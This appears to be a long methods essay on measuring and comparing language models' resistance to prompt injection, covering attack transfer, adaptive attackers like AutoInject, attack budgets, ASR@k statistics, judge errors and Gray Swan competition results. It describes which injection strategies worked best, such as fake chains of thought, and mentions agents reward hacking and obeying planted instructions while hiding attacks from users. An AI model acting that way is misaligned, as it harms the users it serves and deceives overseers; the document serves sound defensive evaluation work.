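| gpt-oss-120b | 27% | 55.0% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 51.1% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 39.1% | 67% |

Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker could develop attacks on the most resistant model and expect them to work on weaker ones. But nobody developed attacks on GPT-5 in this study. Every model faced the same 630 tests, so "transfer" here only means that two models failed the same ones, and the one-sided pattern follows from arithmetic. GPT-5 failed 80 tests, DeepSeek-R1 failed 273, and their published transfer rates imply that both failed the same 71:

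transfer from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1 = 71 / 80 = 88.8%

transfer from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5 = 71 / 273 = 26.0%

The overlap is the same in both directions and only the denominator changes, so a model with few failures will tend to have a high transfer rate, whatever the reason it has so few. Llama 4 Maverick has the second-highest rate in the table, but it completed only 22% of the user's tasks and may have avoided many attacks because it lost track of the task.

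If the two models' failures were unrelated, both would fail about 35 of the same tests, but they share twice as many failures. Some of this overlap may come from the web pages rather than the wording of the attacks, because buttons accounted for 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures and worked much better than links on all six models.

The arithmetic can't fully explain the competition results, because each model contributed different attacks. Opus 4.5 had an ASR of over 10% on attacks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and zero on those from Qwen3 VL, so the attacks must have differed in strength or in the scenarios they came from.

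### Attacks from weaker models

A tester who can't afford to search for attacks on an expensive closed model might search on a small open one instead. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that attacks optimised on open models with about four billion parameters did not transfer to GPT-5. One of its methods, GCG, chooses each piece of text by calculating how it would change the model's output, which requires internal weights that OpenAI doesn't publish for GPT-5. GPT-5 was therefore tested only with GCG attacks made for the open models. Comparing those results directly will make closed models look more resistant than they are.

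Jailbreak studies show that attacks developed on weaker models can sometimes work well on stronger ones. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that attacks on weak open models did not necessarily work on stronger open ones, yet attacks developed on an open model often worked on closed frontier models. In *The Trojan Example* (2025), attacks found on a small Llama model worked well on more capable models, but the small model resisted many attacks from stronger models because it couldn't follow them. A set of complicated attacks can therefore favour the least able model.

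Transfer can also depend on the task. Chen and colleagues trained AutoInject on GPT-5 nano and replayed its attacks on other models. When the attacker's goal was fixed and all the user's tasks involved banking, the ASR was 1.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 45.0% for GPT-4o mini. On eight pairs of user tasks and attacker goals from four kinds of work, it was 55.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 48.3% for GPT-4o mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from the most resistant of the models tested to the least. Eight pairs is a small sample, but the change in ranking is a good reason not to rank models on attacks transferred from a single source.

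### Attackers that adapt

Snyk's live evaluation uses an adaptive attacker, which revises its text after a judge scores the agent's reaction. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used this approach on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used four kinds of attacker: a gradient-based method like GCG, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and people in a competition with over 500 participants. For each defence, they chose the automated methods that seemed likely to work.

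Most of the defences had a reported ASR near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attackers beat most of them more than 90% of the time. One defence, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model still follows it. Its ASR rose from as low as 1% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks to over 95% under the search. Nasr and colleagues tested the defences, often on different benchmarks, and warn against using the figures to rank them. For comparisons of models, the important finding is that a low ASR on fixed attacks guarantees little about resistance to adaptive ones.

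AutoInject uses reinforcement learning too. A small language model with 1.5 billion parameters writes an ending for the attacker's instruction, and the agent under test then runs with the attack in place. The difficulty is that almost every early attempt fails, which gives the attacker nothing to learn from. Chen and colleagues therefore ask another language model whether each new attempt looks more promising than the best one so far. The attacker's reward combines the answers:

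R = α × s + β × u + γ × p

Here, s indicates whether the attack succeeded, u indicates whether the agent still completed the user's task, and p is the estimated probability that the new attempt is better than the previous best. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. A failed attempt can still earn a reward through p, so the attacker can improve before its first success. Training restarts for each combination of user task and attacker goal.

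To measure how much learning helped their attacker, Chen and colleagues removed its training and comparisons, so it could only keep guessing. On banking tasks, this guessing attacker succeeded 90.5% of the time against GPT-4.1 nano and 17.4% against GPT-5 nano. The full attacker succeeded 97.7% and 36.6% of the time. GPT-4.1 nano therefore looked about five times as susceptible as GPT-5 nano under the weaker attacker, but less than three times as susceptible under the stronger one. Weak attackers can exaggerate the relative advantage of resistant models, because a stronger attacker can't add much to a success rate that is already high.

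Adaptive attackers also differ in strength. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time, while AutoInject succeeded 21.9% of the time. However, the tasks were different, and Chen and colleagues point out that the search has access to everything the agent writes, which someone who plants text in an email usually can't see. Human attackers may do better still. On a selected group of defences and scenarios, the search succeeded in 69% of cases and human competitors succeeded in all of them, although the human result combines the attempts of many people and the search is a single program. An adaptive ASR always depends on the attacker, so a low one doesn't rule out that a better attacker would succeed.

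### Equal attack budgets

The number of attempts has to be the same for every model. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of beating Model A and a 5% chance of beating Model B, and that attempts are independent. With 100 attempts, the attacker will beat Model A at least once 63% of the time. With ten attempts, the attacker will beat Model B at least once 40% of the time. Someone who compared these two figures would wrongly conclude that Model A is more vulnerable.

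A very large attack budget hides the difference between two models, because both will almost certainly have failed after 1,000 attempts. Zou reports that this happened in the earlier competition, where people eventually beat every agent regardless of the model. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large resources because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all. For comparing models, it is more useful to measure each model's attack success rate after several different numbers of attempts.

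Competitors rarely attack every model equally often. In Dziemian and colleagues' study, they made about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Opus 4.5. Dividing successes by attempts corrects for the unequal numbers, but not for what the attackers had already learned. People could find a technique on one model and reuse it on another, which may be why some models' success counts rose sharply at certain points. The largest group of near-identical attacks came from a single competitor and worked on nine models. However, Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names, most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the order of the models stayed mostly stable over time. Uneven effort is therefore unlikely to explain the large gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5, though it could affect comparisons between models with similar rates.

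Automated attackers make it easier to set equal budgets. Chen and colleagues allowed AutoInject up to 260 attempts for each combination of task and goal, and gave the other optimising attackers equivalent budgets. The fixed templates had no chance to improve this way, so part of AutoInject's advantage over them comes from making more attempts.

A fair comparison requires matching other test conditions as well as the number of attempts. In the main results, AutoInject's ASR was 12.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 11.5% for GPT-5 nano, but Chen and colleagues tested Claude only on banking tasks, to save money. On those tasks, GPT-5 nano's rate was 36.6%. Claude's provider also ran a filter that may have blocked some attacks, so even the banking comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

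Testers should also use the same attacking model against every target, with the same instructions and access to the same information. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr found that stronger language models write more effective attacks, but that models with safety training sometimes refuse to write them. Each refusal uses up part of the attack budget without testing the target, so testers should count refusals separately from attacks that the target resisted.

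## Scoring the runs and telling a real difference from noise

After running the attacks, the tester has to reduce thousands of transcripts to one score for each model. The ranking of the models can change with the formula or the scorer used, and it can also change by chance if there are too few runs.

### Formulas for the main measures

A test case combines one scenario with one attacker's goal, such as getting the deadline email marked as read. Suppose the tester runs each case many times, and pᵢ is the attacker's chance of success in a single run of case i. Then:

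ASR = mean over cases of pᵢ

ASR@k = mean over cases of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

The term (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ is the chance that k independent attempts on case i all fail. The tester only has an estimate of pᵢ, and putting a rough estimate into the second formula tends to give too low an answer, so it is better to work directly from the number of successful runs. If c of n runs succeeded, the chance that k runs drawn from those n include at least one success is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Three of the ten email runs succeeded, so ASR@2 for that case is 1 − 21/45, or 53%.

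The user's side needs its own measure:

utility under attack = user tasks completed with an attack present / runs with an attack present

Subtracting this from the completion rate without an attack gives the loss of utility.

Comparing an ASR@1 with an ASR@k gives one attack more attempts than the other, a mistake researchers sometimes make. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) re-examined a study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2 13B Chat. The study scored the most promising of 392 responses to each harmful request for the first method, but generated only one response per request for the second. A request with a 1% chance of working each time would work at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time, so the two rates can't show which method is better. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks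 for AI Agents* (Li, Fung et al., 2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and also found that inconsistent metrics limit comparison.

### Failures concentrated in a few scenarios

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives ASR@1 and ASR@15 for several models on 28 scenarios from Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* has similar figures for an older model on a different Gray Swan benchmark. The fourth column below shows what ASR@15 would be if every attempt in every scenario had the same independent chance of success. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that is 1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵, or about 38%.

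| Model | ASR@1 | Attempts (k) | ASR@k with equal, independent chances | Reported ASR@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The reported figures are lower because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The attacker soon succeeds in the easy scenarios, after which further attempts add nothing, and keeps failing in the hard ones. For example, if attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol worked 14.5% of the time in six of the 28 scenarios and never in the other 22, its ASR@1 would be 3.1% and its ASR@15 about 19%, close to the reported figures. The real rates probably vary more gradually across scenarios. Attempts that resemble one another would also lower ASR@15, because they tend to fail together.

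The gap for Claude Opus 5 is weaker evidence because 0.2% is a rounded figure. If the true rate were 0.15% and every attempt had the same chance of success, ASR@15 would be 2.2%, almost exactly what Anthropic reports. But another test in the same system card shows the concentration directly. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a graphical interface. With reasoning on, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. All of them were in the same scenario, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. A company whose agent resembles that scenario therefore faces about 14 times the average risk.

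Concentration can also change which of two models looks safer as the number of attempts grows. Suppose attacks on Model A succeed 1% of the time in every scenario, while attacks on Model B succeed 40% of the time in one scenario out of 20 and never in the others. With one attempt per scenario, Model A looks safer, with an average success rate of 1% compared with 2% for Model B. With 15 attempts per scenario, the average chance that at least one succeeds is 14% for Model A and 5% for Model B.

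Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a reversal of this kind between two jailbreak methods. The method with the lower ASR@1 against GPT-4.1-mini had moved ahead by 15 attempts. They assume that the values of pᵢ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large k, this gives:

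ASR@k ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × k^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The parameter α controls how quickly extra attempts help the attacker, and a low value means many cases have a success rate near zero. With 100 runs per harmful request, the method predicted ASR@1000 to within about two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Feng and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks, so someone using it for planted instructions should first check that the curve fits.

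Sampling settings can change ASR@k without changing ASR@1. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature of two Llama 2 models, the average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose, because some requests that had almost no chance of working gained a small one.

### How many runs a comparison needs

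Suppose one model's true ASR is 2% and another's is 4%. If p₁ and p₂ are the true rates, the number of independent runs needed for each model is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally resistant models will appear to differ in only 5% of such tests. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%. Telling 2% from 4% takes about 1,140 runs per model.

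Comparing the most resistant models takes the most runs because their attack success rates are low. Telling 8% from 16% takes about 255 runs per model, but telling 0.5% from 1% takes about 4,670, even though one model is twice as susceptible as the other in both cases.

Published comparisons don't always give every model the same number of runs. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in mini-SWE-agent on 40 tasks on a simulated computer, with up to 56 different planted attacks. The number of attacked runs ranged from 94 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 1,977 for Gemma 3 12B. Attacks succeeded in 19 of Gemini 3 Flash Preview's 94 runs, an ASR of 20.2%. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true rate, is about 13% to 29%. Ten of the other 18 models have ASRs within that interval, so Gemini 3 Flash Preview's place in the ranking is very uncertain.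 The interval is probably too narrow, because it is calculated as if every run were independent.

### Runs that share a scenario

Two hundred runs of one scenario provide less information than one run of each of 200 scenarios. Runs of the same scenario share a task, tools and attacker's goal, so if one attack works, the next is more likely to work. The test of Claude Opus 5 with 14 scenarios is an extreme example, because all the successes in its 2,800 attempts came from one scenario. Treating the attempts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the ASR of about 0.3% to 0.8%, but a slightly different choice of scenarios might have left that one out or included two more like it.

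Resampling by scenario, which statisticians call a cluster bootstrap, takes this into account:

1. Draw 14 scenarios at random from the 14 in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all 200 runs of each scenario drawn, and count them twice if the scenario comes up twice.
3. Calculate the ASR from these runs.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

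The scenario where Opus 5 was compromised is missing from about 35% of the draws, so their ASR is zero. In a few draws it appears three times, which gives an ASR of 1.6%. The interval is therefore 0% to 1.6%, about three times as wide as the one that treats the attempts as independent. With only 14 scenarios, even this method is approximate.

To compare two models, the tester should draw the same scenarios for both and calculate the difference in ASR each time, so that differences in scenario difficulty don't look like differences between models. In the same test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.14% of the time, 13 times as often as those on Opus 5, and succeeded in seven of the 14 scenarios. If the one scenario in which Opus 5 failed was among those seven, there are six scenarios in which only the older model failed. If either model were equally likely to be the one that failed, all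 six would go the same way about 3% of the time. If Opus 5 failed in a different scenario, the split is seven to one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time. Thousands of attempts therefore provide only moderate evidence that the newer model fails in fewer kinds of situation. More attempts in the same 14 scenarios would add little, so it would be better to spend the money on new scenarios.

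Resampling can't measure uncertainty when no attack succeeds, because every resample also gives a rate of zero. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 in a browser with its strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. A common rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of independent cases, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 2.3% of scenarios like these.

### Security by incompetence

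ASR is also lower when a model tries to obey planted text but lacks the skill to finish the attack. Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *WASP*, measured this with web-browsing agents on copies of GitLab, a site where programmers share code, and Reddit. The attacker's goals included deleting the user's project and changing the email address on the user's account. They recorded how often the agent started to follow the attacker and how often it achieved the attacker's goal. The last column divides one by the other:

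| Model | Started to follow the attacker | Achieved the attacker's goal | Share of those started that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 51.2% | 2.4% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 50.0% | 3.6% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.3% | 2.4% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.6% | 1.2% | 5% |

Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence" in the abstract of *WASP*. Claude Sonnet 3.7 followed the attacker in half the tests but completed the attack in only 3.6%. A more skilled model that was just as easily misled would complete far more attacks. The four models below o1 have percentages that match one, two, two and three successes out of 84, so their order in the third column means almost nothing. The agents also ran in different scaffolds, which may explain some of the differences. All five models are now old, but the same problem arises when comparing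 a small, cheap model with a large one. Anyone who plans to upgrade an agent's model should look at how often the agent starts to follow the attacker as well as how often it completes the attack.

Later researchers have changed WASP in ways that affect the score. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts an attack as successful as soon as it diverts the agent from the user's task. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) notes that an agent could finish one of the original user tasks, posting a fixed comment on an issue, without reading the planted text. In its version, the right comment depends on what the issue says, so the agent has to read the issue.

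### Low attack rates and lost usefulness

An agent that stopped working whenever it saw a suspicious sentence would have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero but be useless for managing a busy inbox. Its refusals would count as successful defences under ASR, so only utility under attack would reveal the problem.

Models with the same attack success rate (ASR) can differ in how many of the user's tasks they complete under attack. In INFUSE, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano both had an ASR of 8.4%, the second lowest of the 19 models. Under attack, Claude Haiku 4.5's task completion fell from 75.0% to 52.6%, while GPT-5 nano's fell only from 65.0% to 63.3%.

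Open refusals can't explain the loss, because Nguyen and colleagues recorded them in only 0.1% of Claude Haiku 4.5's attacked runs, and in no more than 1.0% for any model. The agent may have become distracted or given up without saying so, so a low refusal rate doesn't guarantee that it stayed useful. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because the 75.0% comes from 40 runs, one for each task, and has a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%. Some tasks also suited more of the attacks than others, so they count for more in the attacked average.

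Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ASR, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as resistance, because a spending limit cut its runs short and stopped both attacks and ordinary work. Its completion rate without an attack was only 62.5%, lower than that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, a clue that a tester who saw only the ASR would have missed.

A model with high utility under attack can still be unsafe. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, and the attack succeeded in 26.3%. These add up to 120.6%, so both must have happened in at least 20.6% of runs. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a legitimate part of the job. It would be useful to also report the share of runs in which the agent completed the user's task and the attack failed.

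### Who decides that an attack worked

INFUSE scores every run twice. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the transcript and decides whether the planted text influenced what the agent did. A program also checks for evidence such as an uploaded file or a changed password. The average ASR across the 19 models is 19.6% when scored by the judge and 15.4% when scored by the program.

The gap isn't the same for every model:

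| Model | ASR, judge model | ASR, program |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% |

The judge rates Llama 3.2 3B as more susceptible than GPT-5, but the program rates it as less susceptible. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 50 runs on which the scorers disagreed. When only the judge reported a success, the agent had usually begun to act on the attack without producing the result that the program checks for. This is another case of incompetence, since the smallest Llama model often didn't finish what it had started.

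GPT-5.4 ranks fifth by the judge and sixteenth by the program. According to Nguyen and colleagues, when only the program reported a success, the agent's ordinary work had usually happened to match the evidence. But the judge may have missed real successes in some of these cases. On a sample of runs labelled by people, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, missed 24 of the 60 successful attacks. The sample deliberately included many difficult runs, so the judge probably misses a smaller share overall. A majority vote of three judge models from different developers agreed with the human labels much more closely, scoring 0.92 compared with 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini alone, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

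A judge that makes mistakes can still rank models correctly if it makes them at the same rate for every model. Chouldechova and colleagues write the measured rate as:

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Here a is the true ASR, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failed attacks it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attacks on two systems succeed half the time, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the outputs from each. But it misses more successes on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second, so it reports an ASR of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. Testers therefore need to measure both kinds of error separately for each model, not just the judge's overall accuracy.

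False alarms distort the measured ASR most when the true rate is low. If 0.2% of attacks on a model succeed and the judge wrongly marks 1% of the failed attacks as successes, the measured ASR will be about 1.2%, most of it error. A measured difference between two highly resistant models could then come from one model's writing style confusing the judge more often.

The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the score. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to 400 requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them with 12 differently worded prompts. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the judge's prompt. The study tested harmful responses to users' requests, not prompt injection.

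The order of the models was more stable than the rates. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orders are identical, averaged 0.89 between pairs of prompts. DeepSeek V3 came last with every prompt. In the middle of the table, GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one prompt (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower one with another (15.0% against 16.8%). Zhang also resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times, and the order of these two models depended on the prompt in 83.6% of the resamples. The study can't show which prompt is most accurate, because no human labelled the responses.

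Judge wording may matter less for planted instructions. In Zhang's results, most of the variation came from copyright requests, where the judge has to decide how close a paraphrase is to the original. The harmful rate for those requests varied by up to 39.6 percentage points between judge prompts, compared with 3.5 for cybercrime. Scoring a planted instruction can leave little to interpret, as when a program checks whether an email has been marked as read. Deciding whether the assistant's summary hid the attack from the user is harder.

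## Differences between developers in published comparisons

Gray Swan, the company that runs the arena, was involved in most of the prominent comparisons between developers. It hosted a 2025 competition that Zou described in a talk, and another that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026. In July, Anthropic used Gray Swan's scenarios to compare Claude Opus 5 with other developers' models. The newest results are on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website launched on 1 December that lists safety results for 78 models. Its main figures for prompt injection appear in news reports by iAfrica, which relays TechCrunch, and Fakti (*Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*).

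| Comparison | Design | What the rate measures | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 competition, described by Zou | People attacked 50 agents from ten developers | Successes per chat | About 4% overall |
| March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues | 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models | Successes per attempt | Claude Opus 4.5 0.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.5% |
| July 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 system card | Gray Swan's attacks in 28 scenarios | At least one success in 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5 2.0%, Meta's Muse Spark 16.5%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% |
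| November 2026, Gray Swan's Hazard Hunt | People attacked 24 models | Successes per attempt | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra 0.3%, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 11.4% |
| December 2026, Gray Swan's tracker | Private test items | At least one success in 15 attacks | Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |

Only rates in the same row are comparable. For example, Opus 5 has a higher figure than Opus 4.5, but it faced 15 attempts instead of one. Agreement between rows is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five rows rely on participants in Gray Swan's competitions or on its attack data. If one developer had trained its models on similar attacks, those models would look good throughout the table.

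### Competitions with human attackers

Participants in the 2025 competition caused about 60,000 policy violations, one for every 25 chats, which implies about 1.5 million chats. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes one of the competition's measures, which counts a model as failing a challenge if even one attempt succeeds. After many attempts, this measure no longer distinguishes between models.

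One success in 25 chats is 4%, slightly more than the later competition's overall rate of 3.2%. The lower rate isn't evidence that models had improved, because most of that competition's scenarios counted an attack only if it stayed hidden from the user.

The concealment rule also widened the gap between developers. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the remaining criteria in about 53% of those cases. Together these give its attack success rate (ASR) of 8.5%. The same arithmetic in reverse gives a rough rate of harmful actions for each Claude model:

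| Model | ASR | Share of harmful actions that also met the criteria for the reply | Harmful actions per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 53% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | 2.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times as susceptible as Claude Opus 4.5 by ASR, but only about eight times as susceptible by harmful actions alone. Opus 4.5's lead over Haiku 4.5 also shrinks, from 2.6 times to about 1.5, because Opus 4.5 more often revealed the attack in its reply after obeying it. The last column is approximate because nine of the 41 scenarios used only one of the two checks, but it is the better guide for an agent that runs unattended, where nobody reads the reply in time to undo the damage.

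Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37 of the main scenarios, while Opus 4.5 failed in 13. Dziemian and colleagues note that without the graphical interface scenarios, where Gemini did poorly, it would still have ranked last, but much closer to the other models.

The range was even wider in Gray Swan's Hazard Hunt, which ran from 16 to 27 November 2026 and in which Nemotron 3.5 Super VL broke 38 times as often as GPT-6.1 Terra. However, Gray Swan uses its competitions to collect both jailbreaks and prompt injections, so these figures may partly reflect how well models refuse harmful requests from their own users.

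The attackers may have changed as well. The competition behind the March paper had a $40,000 prize pool, while Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported $300,000 in prizes for the new arena in October. Larger prizes could attract more skilled attackers and raise every model's ASR even if no model had become weaker. Trends across competitions are therefore hard to interpret, but comparisons within one competition avoid this problem.

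### Two tests with 15 attempts

Anthropic's system card and the tracker both report ASR@15, but their results can be merged into one list only if both tests used the same scenarios and attacks. A merged list would put Opus 5, at 2.0%, just ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, at 2.3%. The tests have the same supplier and the same limit of 15 attempts, but that doesn't establish that their scenarios and attacks match. The tracker's list of changes refers to "Indirect Prompt Injection Benchmark 2.0", and a new version number usually means that at least some of the test has changed.

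Testing the same model on both would help show whether the results are comparable. If GPT-5.6 Sol had an ASR@15 far from 20% on the tracker, the two tests would clearly differ in difficulty. A result near 20% would suggest that the tests are comparable but not prove it, because two different sets of attacks can be equally hard for one model. Until several models have been compared this way, it is safest to read the two rankings separately.

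The system card's ranking is based on only 28 scenarios, so each one can change a model's score by up to 3.6 percentage points. Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by 3.5 points, so a single scenario in which attackers always beat one model and never the other could account for the whole gap. Opus 5's lead over Muse Spark is better evidence of a real difference, because it is 14.5 points, or about four scenarios' worth.

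The tracker's gaps are much larger. They also can't be a side effect of allowing 15 attempts, although the order of two models can reverse as the number of attempts increases. The average success rate of a single attempt must lie between ASR@15 divided by 15 and ASR@15 itself. That rate is therefore at least 4.3% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and at most 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, so Argon would also do better than Kimi in a single-attempt test with the same attacks and scenarios.

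The tracker is good evidence that Google has caught up with the leaders, but weak evidence that it has passed them. iAfrica describes Anthropic's models as close behind Google's two. By the usual formula for sample size, telling a true rate of 2.3% from one of 2.5% would take about 92,000 independent test cases for each model.

### Models from the same developer

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on a model's family and training than on its general ability. The three Claude models in their competition all had attack success rates of 1.3% or less, and the GPT models' rates were also well below the rest. Models from one developer usually share much of their training, so this pattern would be expected if training explains the gap between developers.

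But the evidence for clustering comes from only three of the nine developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon, because each of the others had just one model among the 13. The competition can't show whether Google's models resemble one another, for example, because it included only Gemini 2.5 Pro. Besides safety training, related models may also have similar architectures and pretraining data, and they usually use the same format to distinguish the user's words from a tool's output.

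The types of attack that worked differed only partly by developer. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful overall was a fake chain of thought, in which the planted text imitates the agent's own reasoning. It worked 4.3% of the time and ranked among the best strategies against Claude, GPT and open-weight models. Text that imitated code syntax and delimiters was comparatively effective against both Claude and GPT models, perhaps because their developers train them in similar ways. Open-weight models had other weak points.

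The Decoder reported that a single attack in the 2025 competition worked 58% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The similar rates suggest that the models shared a weakness that Google had not removed between the two generations. The weakness may not be specific to Google, since other attacks in the competition often worked on several developers' models.

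Guo and colleagues provide more direct evidence that training matters, because their extra training made GPT-5-Mini better at prioritizing higher-ranked instructions. But Meta's SecAlign-70B was trained specifically to resist prompt injection and was still one of the more vulnerable models in the March competition.

A developer's position can also change quickly. Google's model came last in the March paper, but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did much better on the replayed attacks. By December the two Gemini 4 models were at the top of the tracker, among the most resistant models available.

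Anthropic's models differ greatly from one generation to the next. The 13-fold gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in the system card's graphical interface test is nearly as large as the 17-fold gap between the best and worst models in the March competition.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break in the November competition, so Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each come first in at least one of these comparisons. The tests used different attacks and different models, so it is impossible to tell how often the lead changed. Still, the results show that a developer's name is no substitute for testing the particular model. Training probably explains much of the gap, but developers revise it with each release, so what matters is how a given generation was trained.

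Developers do not appear to perform consistently across safety tests. The tracker also measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a high score on an ordinary task, and Google's lead on prompt injection did not extend to this measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating, at 0.8%. Gray Swan lists 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, according to Fakti.

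### Open-weight and closed models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because the developer publishes the trained parameters, generally do worse against prompt injection. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the two weakest models named in reports of the tracker's results, both come from developers that release open-weight models. In the March paper, the four open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than the Claude and GPT models and Grok 4.

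Several exceptions cast doubt on whether publishing the weights itself makes models more susceptible. The closed Gemini 2.5 Pro came last in the live competition. Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, also closed, did almost as badly on replayed attacks as the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B. In Korgul and colleagues' test of web agents, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b did slightly better than the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash.

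Published weights help an attacker who uses a method that needs them, such as GCG. Competitors in the March study had no such advantage, because they typed their attacks into a web page and watched how the model responded, whether or not its weights were public. The difference the study found must therefore come from the models or from how their hosts ran them.

Less safety training could plausibly explain why open-weight models are more susceptible than closed ones. Such training is expensive, and a developer that gives its model away may have less reason to pay for it. Hidden filters on closed models are a less likely explanation for the March results, because Dziemian and colleagues had asked providers to switch them off.

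These results fit a general weakness in open-weight models better than one specific to Chinese developers, although they cover too few models to settle the question. The two are easy to confuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* discusses the risks in connection with China's embrace of such models, and three of the four open-weight models in the March competition were Chinese. The fourth, Meta's SecAlign-70B, was also relatively vulnerable, and Nemotron, the weakest model in the tracker's published highlights, comes from Nvidia, an American company.

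The weakness matters most to companies that run a model on their own servers, because nobody else will filter what the model reads. According to iAfrica, Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told TechCrunch that such companies want to know whether a model has reasonable alignment built in. Because they have the weights, they can also train the model further or put their own filter in front of it. The tracker's figure applies to the model as tested, so a company that adds such protections needs to test the result again.

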